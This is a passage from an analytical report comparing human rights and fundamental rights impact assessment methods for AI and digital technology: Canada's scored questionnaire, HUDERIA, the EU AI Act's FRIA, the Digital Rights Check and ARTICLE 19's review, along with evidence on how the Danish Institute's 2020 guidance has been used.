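A single mitigation point can determine whether a human must make the final decision in someone's case. Suppose a project has 90 risk points, or 53%, which puts it in Level III. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but a 62nd takes it past the 80% threshold, which cuts its score by 15% to 76.5, or 45%, and moves it to Level II. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a human must make the final decision at Level III but not at Level II. Mantelero objects that the government offers no evidence for either the 80% threshold or the 15% reduction,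 and both were still in the tool in May 2026.

The scoring gives departments little reason to consult. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department can score zero on it and still earn the full reduction. The instructions also tell staff to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. On the risk questions, a system can therefore appear safer because the department knows less about it.

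Mantelero also criticises the tool for giving rights too little weight and for adding different kinds of harm together. He analysed an earlier version, and the government has changed the scoring repeatedly, but in the current version questions about data still carry slightly more points than questions about impact (55 against 52). He does praise the tool for asking whether the department considered an alternative to automation. Outsiders can also see how a department reached its result more easily than they can with an HRIA, because the tool has fixed scoring and mandatory publication, while an HRIA team relies on judgement and the company may withhold the report.

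#### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the HUDERIA methodology in November 2024, and a supporting set of lists for identifying risks followed in November 2025. Both appear in the Council's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). Neither has legal effect, even for countries that have joined the Council's treaty on AI, and users may apply only the parts they want.

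HUDERIA has four elements: an analysis of the system and its context, consultation, a detailed assessment of impacts, and a mitigation plan. After the first element, users may stop if the system is unlikely to affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. They also consider whether existing technology or processes could solve the problem better than AI.

HUDERIA is the closest of the three to the guidance. Its users judge severity by scale, scope and reversibility, and its five criteria for consultation closely match the guidance's five process criteria. However, under the guidance, affected people participate in "all stages" of the assessment, while HUDERIA refers to "the relevant elements of the process" and makes consultation optional. The guidance also does not allow benefits to offset harm, whereas HUDERIA users weigh a system's benefits against its risks when deciding whether to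 build it, although they must separately consider whether it is incompatible with human rights.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, included a numerical formula in its original proposal for HUDERIA. Mantelero pointed out that the proposal counted affected people in fixed bands, the lowest of which ran up to 10,000. If a health system discriminated against all 5,000 people with a rare disease, the harm would fall into the lowest band. In the adopted version, which has no bands, users consider what proportion of a group the system harms. They can also choose how to combine severity and probability, so two organisations could follow HUDERIA and rate the same system differently.

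#### The FRIA

The European Parliament wanted to require a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) for nearly all high-risk AI systems, but the final AI Act requires one from far fewer users. According to Mantelero, the requirement covers only public bodies, private providers of public services, and those who use AI for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. An ordinary private company that screens job applicants with AI does not have to do a FRIA, even though hiring algorithms are among the guidance's main examples of discrimination. Developers of high-risk systems must separately consider fundamental rights before selling them, but they cannot fully foresee how and where customers will use the systems. Ljungholm (2026) wants the EU to extend the FRIA to all high-risk commercial uses.

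Parliament also wanted most organisations to involve representatives of affected groups and to give the bodies they consulted six weeks to respond. The final Act says only that organisations "could involve" such representatives where appropriate. Organisations must notify a market surveillance authority of the results. The Act sets no specific fine for neglecting a FRIA, and Mantelero fears that some countries will exempt public bodies from fines, as has happened with the GDPR.

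The duty was originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed postponing it, so organisations should check which date now applies. The Act also requires the EU's AI Office to develop a template questionnaire. The office had not yet produced it when Mantelero wrote in 2024, so organisations should check for an official version before designing their own. He thinks a questionnaire can help with planning but cannot replace an expert's analysis of a particular case. For example, an AI camera system raises different issues in a school than at a national border.

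### Expert measurement and open-ended judgement

Mantelero credits the guidance with opening the debate about using human rights impact assessments (HRIAs) for digital technology. He wants experts conducting a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) to examine each right separately, plan the assessment around the context, and repeat it when circumstances change, as in an HRIA. But he argues that simply copying HRIA models would not work for AI.

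Mantelero criticises HRIAs partly because companies have mainly used them to respond to a crisis and could choose which recommendations to follow, whereas a FRIA must come before the system is in use and lead to action. His criticism of their timing fits older practice better than the guidance. His examples of late assessments concern mines, while the guidance recommends starting early in a product's development. He is right, however, that nothing obliges a company to follow an HRIA's recommendations.

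Mantelero argues that HRIAs suit industrial projects that affect many rights in one place, while AI products often operate worldwide and affect only a few rights. A narrower assessment would be quicker, but Kernell and Veiberg warn that starting with only privacy or discrimination creates blind spots. Mantelero makes an exception for large language models because their many uses could affect any right. This exception will cover more important cases as companies build these models into more products.

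His most useful criticism is that designers need some measure of risk to compare different versions of a system. He proposes rating each right on two dimensions, using four grades from low to very high:

- likelihood, which combines the probability of harm with the share of the potentially affected group that is exposed to it;
- severity, which combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to overcome and reverse it.

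A table called a risk matrix shows the overall grade for each combination. A bank could grade the risk of discrimination for its current credit-scoring system, remove a suspect variable and grade the risk again. If the grade stayed the same, the change would not have been enough. Strong data protection could not make up for the discrimination, because Mantelero never combines grades for different rights.

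Mantelero's method would supply the rule for combining grades that the guidance lacks. It would still require judgement, because he wants experts to design the matrix for each case, and two teams could design different ones. As evidence for the method, he cites positive feedback from experts at three meetings between 2022 and 2024, which suggests that the method is understandable but not that separate teams would reach the same grades. The method also drops the priority that Kernell and Veiberg give to severity over likelihood.

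The two approaches also give affected people different roles. Mantelero criticises the AI Act for neglecting participation, but in his method experts set the grades and consultation only informs them. Kernell and Veiberg want rightsholders or their proxies to help judge severity, and expect the team to explain any grade that does not reflect their views. This gives people some influence over the result, which matters because an expert may see the loss of a benefit as minor when it is disastrous for a family that depends on it.

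Broad participation is hardest when an algorithm creates the group it harms. Suppose a lender's system gives low scores to people who shop late at night and have recently moved house. They have no organisation to represent them and may not know that they have anything in common. Mantelero raises this problem without solving it, and proxies are only a partial solution because nobody has experience speaking for such a group. The assessment team would have to find the pattern in the lender's data before it could look for people to consult.

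## Use of the guidance since 2020

Several organisations have listed the guidance or reused the institute's method, but the institute, the OECD and the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 do not identify any company or public body that has completed an HRIA under it. A catalogue entry shows only that somebody knows the guidance exists. Building the guidance into another tool takes more commitment, and using it to carry out an HRIA takes more still. For rightsholders, the most important evidence would be that a company then changed a product or a decision.

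### Assessments from before 2020

The three company assessments that Kernell and Veiberg describe took place before the guidance came out, so they are examples of what companies were already doing, not of the guidance's use.

The assessors spent about two weeks in Sri Lanka over two visits and interviewed around thirty civil society organisations and other experts. Facebook led the focus groups with its users, accompanied by the assessors. The guidance later advised holding most meetings with rightsholders without company staff. Facebook published an executive summary in 2020, two years after the assessment.

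Telia's assessments ran from October 2015 to May 2016 and covered its subsidiaries in Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. The consultants held about 50 interviews with rightsholders, human rights defenders, civil society groups and others, or about eight per country if that is the total for all six.

Google's assessment covered a tool that lets media companies find celebrities in their footage by comparing each frame with a database of licensed images. The assessors consulted independent experts and people the tool might affect, and concentrated on the people at heightened risk. Google published an executive summary in 2019.

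The consultancy BSR did this work for Telia and Google, and another consultancy, Article One, did it for Facebook. A BSR employee was also one of the expert reviewers of the guidance, so existing practice helped shape it.

### The planned test and update

Kernell and Veiberg called the 2020 text a first version. They expected to spend 2021 applying it in practice and collecting lessons, and then to update it. The Danish Institute for Human Rights says the project ended in 2021, but in July 2024 its project page still had no trial results or revised edition. The institute was still inviting suggestions for improvement on its publication page. It may have run trials without publishing the results.

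The Institute had made a similar promise before. The *HRIA Guidance and Toolbox* (2016), the trial version of the general toolbox, came with a plan to gather experience in 2016 and 2017 and then revise the text. The revision appeared in 2020, four years after the trial version. At the same pace, a new edition of the digital guidance would have come out in 2024.

A trial could have helped answer questions the guidance leaves open, such as how many rightsholders a team should consult and whether two teams would rank the same harms similarly. The guidance was also written before AI chatbots became widespread, although its examples of synthetic speech and manipulated video involve some of the same risks.

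### The institute's later guides

The Danish Institute for Human Rights later republished the guidance's ten criteria on their own in *Key principles for human rights impact assessment of digital business activities*. The document is undated, but it describes the EU's AI Act as "proposed", so it predates the Act's adoption in 2024. It also points to newer EU laws that may require companies to examine their effects on people, including the Digital Services Act and the directives on sustainability reporting and due diligence. It is not the promised update, because its criteria come from the 2020 text.

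In December 2025 the institute and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) published *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which covers the assessment under the EU's AI Act. The guide divides the work into five phases and is mainly for public authorities, though other organisations can use it. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch and the researcher Michele Loi contributed much of its questionnaire template. ECNL warns against treating the FRIA as a checklist and wants organisations to use the results when deciding whether to deploy a system, not just to justify the decision afterwards. In *Fundamental rights impact assessments*, ECNL adds that organisations can voluntarily do a similar assessment for lower-risk uses.

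ECNL did not mention the 2020 guidance when it announced the new guide, and having the same number of phases does not prove a link between the two. The new guide shows that the institute is still working on impact assessment. A public authority that has to do a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) would probably do better to start with the new guide, because the 2020 guidance is five years older and was written mostly for companies.

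### Listings and citations

The OECD lists Kernell and Veiberg's guidance in its online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI and invites the guidance's users to submit accounts of their experience. In January 2026 the entry contained no accounts. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre also lists the guidance as a featured tool on its page *Human rights due diligence impact assessment*, which provides resources for companies and campaigners.

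Citations can be misleading because the institute has two similar methods, the general Human Rights Impact Assessment Toolbox and the digital guidance. A Council of Europe (2021) working paper on assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law refers to the toolbox. That may help explain why the consultation criteria in HUDERIA, which the Council adopted three years later, are so close to the institute's, but it is weak evidence of the digital guidance's influence.

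### The Digital Rights Check

The Digital Rights Check, a free web questionnaire for people who work on development projects, is the best evidence that the institute's method has been used in another tool. The institute developed it with GIZ, the German government's agency for technical cooperation. The institute's *Unveiling the digital rights check* attributes the need for the questionnaire partly to the growth in digital development projects, citing the World Bank, which had six in 2019 and 29 in 2021.

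The institute mainly contributed its knowledge of human rights assessment to the Digital Rights Check. The institute's *Web-based human rights impact assessment guidance for digital development projects* describes the tool as building on the institute's earlier work on human rights impact assessment. KfW, Germany's state development bank, attributes the recommendations in its own version to the knowledge of the institute, GIZ's human rights programme and KfW's specialists. GIZ's *Introducing the Digital Rights Check* lists the 2020 guidance as a related resource. The tool's questionnaire uses the guidance's term "digital activities" and covers many of the same topics, but it is unclear which questions come from the guidance and which from the institute's other work.

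Users first enter the project's phase, the technologies it involves and what those technologies do, such as storing data or hosting posts. In GIZ's version they then answer questions about data protection, AI, the country, marginalised groups, accessibility, consultation, reporting and remedy. An answer can bring up a comment, a list of rights at risk and a recommendation. For instance, if nobody has done a privacy assessment, the Check flags the right to privacy and displays a recommendation that staff find out whether they need one. If an assessment exists, the recommendation is to check whether it covers other human rights well enough.

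One of GIZ's examples is a project to help small farmers in South Asia grow more with less water. During the pandemic, the team moves some of its meetings with community leaders online. This would not usually be called a digital project, but the platform records people's names, when they log on and what they write, and all the project's partners can see the data. The team should therefore answer the questions about collecting, storing and sharing data and about hosting what users write.

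Users can continue without knowing which digital activities their project involves, but the Check then leaves out the questions specific to those activities. This resembles the flaw in Canada's scored questionnaire, because staff who know less about a system may receive fewer warnings about it.

Another version is for development finance institutions, which lend to companies or invest in them. GIZ asks these users whether they are screening a possible client or monitoring an existing one. A lender could use it before financing a company that scores borrowers automatically, and again afterwards to look for discrimination that has already happened. KfW's version is for projects it finances with governments. KfW recommends repeating the Check from project design to the evaluation after the project ends, because different risks appear at each stage.

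At the end, GIZ gives users an overview of possible risks and recommendations. GIZ explains in its *FAQ* that the result does not determine whether the project should go ahead. KfW also cautions that its recommendations are generic and not tailored to the particular project.

The Check is much quicker than an HRIA, but it cannot replace one. The guidance calls for an independent team, whereas project staff can complete the Check themselves and can answer its questions about consultation without having consulted anyone. It is useful because it shows people with little knowledge of human rights where they need to look further, and the guidance could then help them do so. GIZ and KfW evidently valued the institute's expertise, but the existence of the Check does not show how often their staff complete it or whether they change projects as a result.

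### ARTICLE 19's review

The fullest outside judgement of the method comes from ARTICLE 19's *HRIA/HRDD Methodology Review* (2023). ARTICLE 19 was designing a tool with which communities could assess technology companies themselves, especially in Myanmar, Vietnam and China. It collected 122 documents, shortlisted six methods and compared three in depth:

- *Getting It Right*, a method for communities that the Canadian organisation Rights & Democracy first developed and Oxfam later revised;
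- the institute's general toolbox, with the 2020 guidance as its digital supplement;
- BSR's method, also with a digital supplement.

ARTICLE 19 found the institute's published method far more comprehensive than BSR's, which is hard to apply without BSR's help. It praised both methods for their close links to the UN Guiding Principles and for using language familiar to businesses. It also liked that both credit companies for measures already in place, which may make companies more willing to accept further recommendations.

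Its criticisms mostly reflect the needs of communities. The writing is formal and technical, and users of the general toolbox have to work across several long documents, though the digital guidance is easier to navigate. More seriously, the company decides the scope of the assessment and can leave out affected communities. Independent assessors would not solve this if the company's terms of reference had already excluded the people most at risk.

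ARTICLE 19 also objected that assessors using the institute's method meet rightsholders only after gathering detailed information, while *Getting It Right* starts with the community. The objection is only partly fair to the digital guidance, because Kernell and Veiberg ask whether rightsholders or their proxies helped to design the assessment and draft its terms of reference, which would require earlier contact. In practice, though, a team that begins with the company's documents may settle on its main questions before it meets anyone outside the company.

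ARTICLE 19 chose *Getting It Right* as the foundation for its own tool. It planned to add the UN Guiding Principles' severity criteria and categories of company involvement, which the institute and BSR also use. It wanted the tool to have plain language, local translations and an offline version. It also proposed scoring the affected rights to help set priorities.

An ARTICLE 19 employee was among the reviewers of the 2020 guidance, so the organisation had some connection to it. Its criticisms are still specific enough to be useful. However, its review compared written methods and did not test whether assessors find more harm with one method than with another.

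### Digital public infrastructure

Global Partners Digital, whose Richard Wingfield gave input on the guidance, published a separate framework in June 2026. *Human Rights Impact Assessment for Digital Public Infrastructure* (Payne and Canales, 2026) covers systems that many public and private services depend on, such as digital identity, payments and data sharing. It calls the institute's HRIA methods valuable but says they "may not be fully equipped" for such systems.

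Payne and Canales cite reports that Uganda's national identity system left out more than 500,000 people, limiting their access to services and civic life. Failures in recording and checking fingerprints or other biometric data particularly affected elderly and rural people. The authorities also used the system to register and verify voters in the disputed 2021 election. A fault in identification can therefore deprive someone of both a public service and a vote, and several public bodies and private suppliers may share responsibility. When so many services rely on one system, it is also hard to withdraw it or remedy the harm.

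The 2020 guidance applies to public bodies, includes cumulative impacts and recommends that companies share their findings. But it works best when one organisation commissions the assessment and can carry out most of the action plan. A supplier to a national identity system, for example, could follow the guidance carefully and still have no power over the ministry that makes registration compulsory.

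Payne and Canales present their framework as a response to gaps in existing methods, and do not describe it as a new version of the institute's. It has four stages and covers a system's whole life, including its closure. It shares some basic features with the guidance, such as consulting proxies when direct participation is not feasible. Payne and Canales also thank an institute employee for her input. They deliberately provide no templates, indicators or set procedures for gathering evidence, so a government using their framework would need more detailed instructions, some of which the guidance could supply.

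### Completed assessments and changed products

ARTICLE 19 also counted public assessments and similar work in the digital sector. It found ten examples for BSR's method, five for Article One's and one for the institute's. ARTICLE 19 counted the institute's general toolbox and its digital supplement together, so the one example may not have used the 2020 guidance. The source for that example is a submission by the institute on freedom of expression and the private sector. The reviewer also knew of one unpublished digital assessment that used the institute's method, but did not name the organisation or say which text the assessors followed.

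Some of the other assessments came out after the guidance. BSR published an assessment of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2021 and one of the business software sector in 2022, and Meta published a summary of Article One's work on the Philippines in December 2021. A company that hires a consultancy usually gets the consultancy's own method, which may be one reason why the institute's method rarely appears in the count. Consultants may also borrow from the guidance without mentioning it, and there is no public record of an HRIA that a company keeps confidential.

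The count ends in September 2023, so it excludes any use of the guidance to assess the AI products of 2025 and 2026. The OECD's catalogue would be a natural place to report such an assessment, but its entry for the guidance still listed none at the start of 2026.

There is even less evidence of changed products or decisions. Kernell and Veiberg do not report what Google changed after its assessment, and Telia had announced its sale before its assessments began. The clearest example of a decision that relied on the guidance is ARTICLE 19's modest choice to leave ethical impact assessments and technology assessments out of its review. It cited the institute's view that they are less rigorous than an HRIA.
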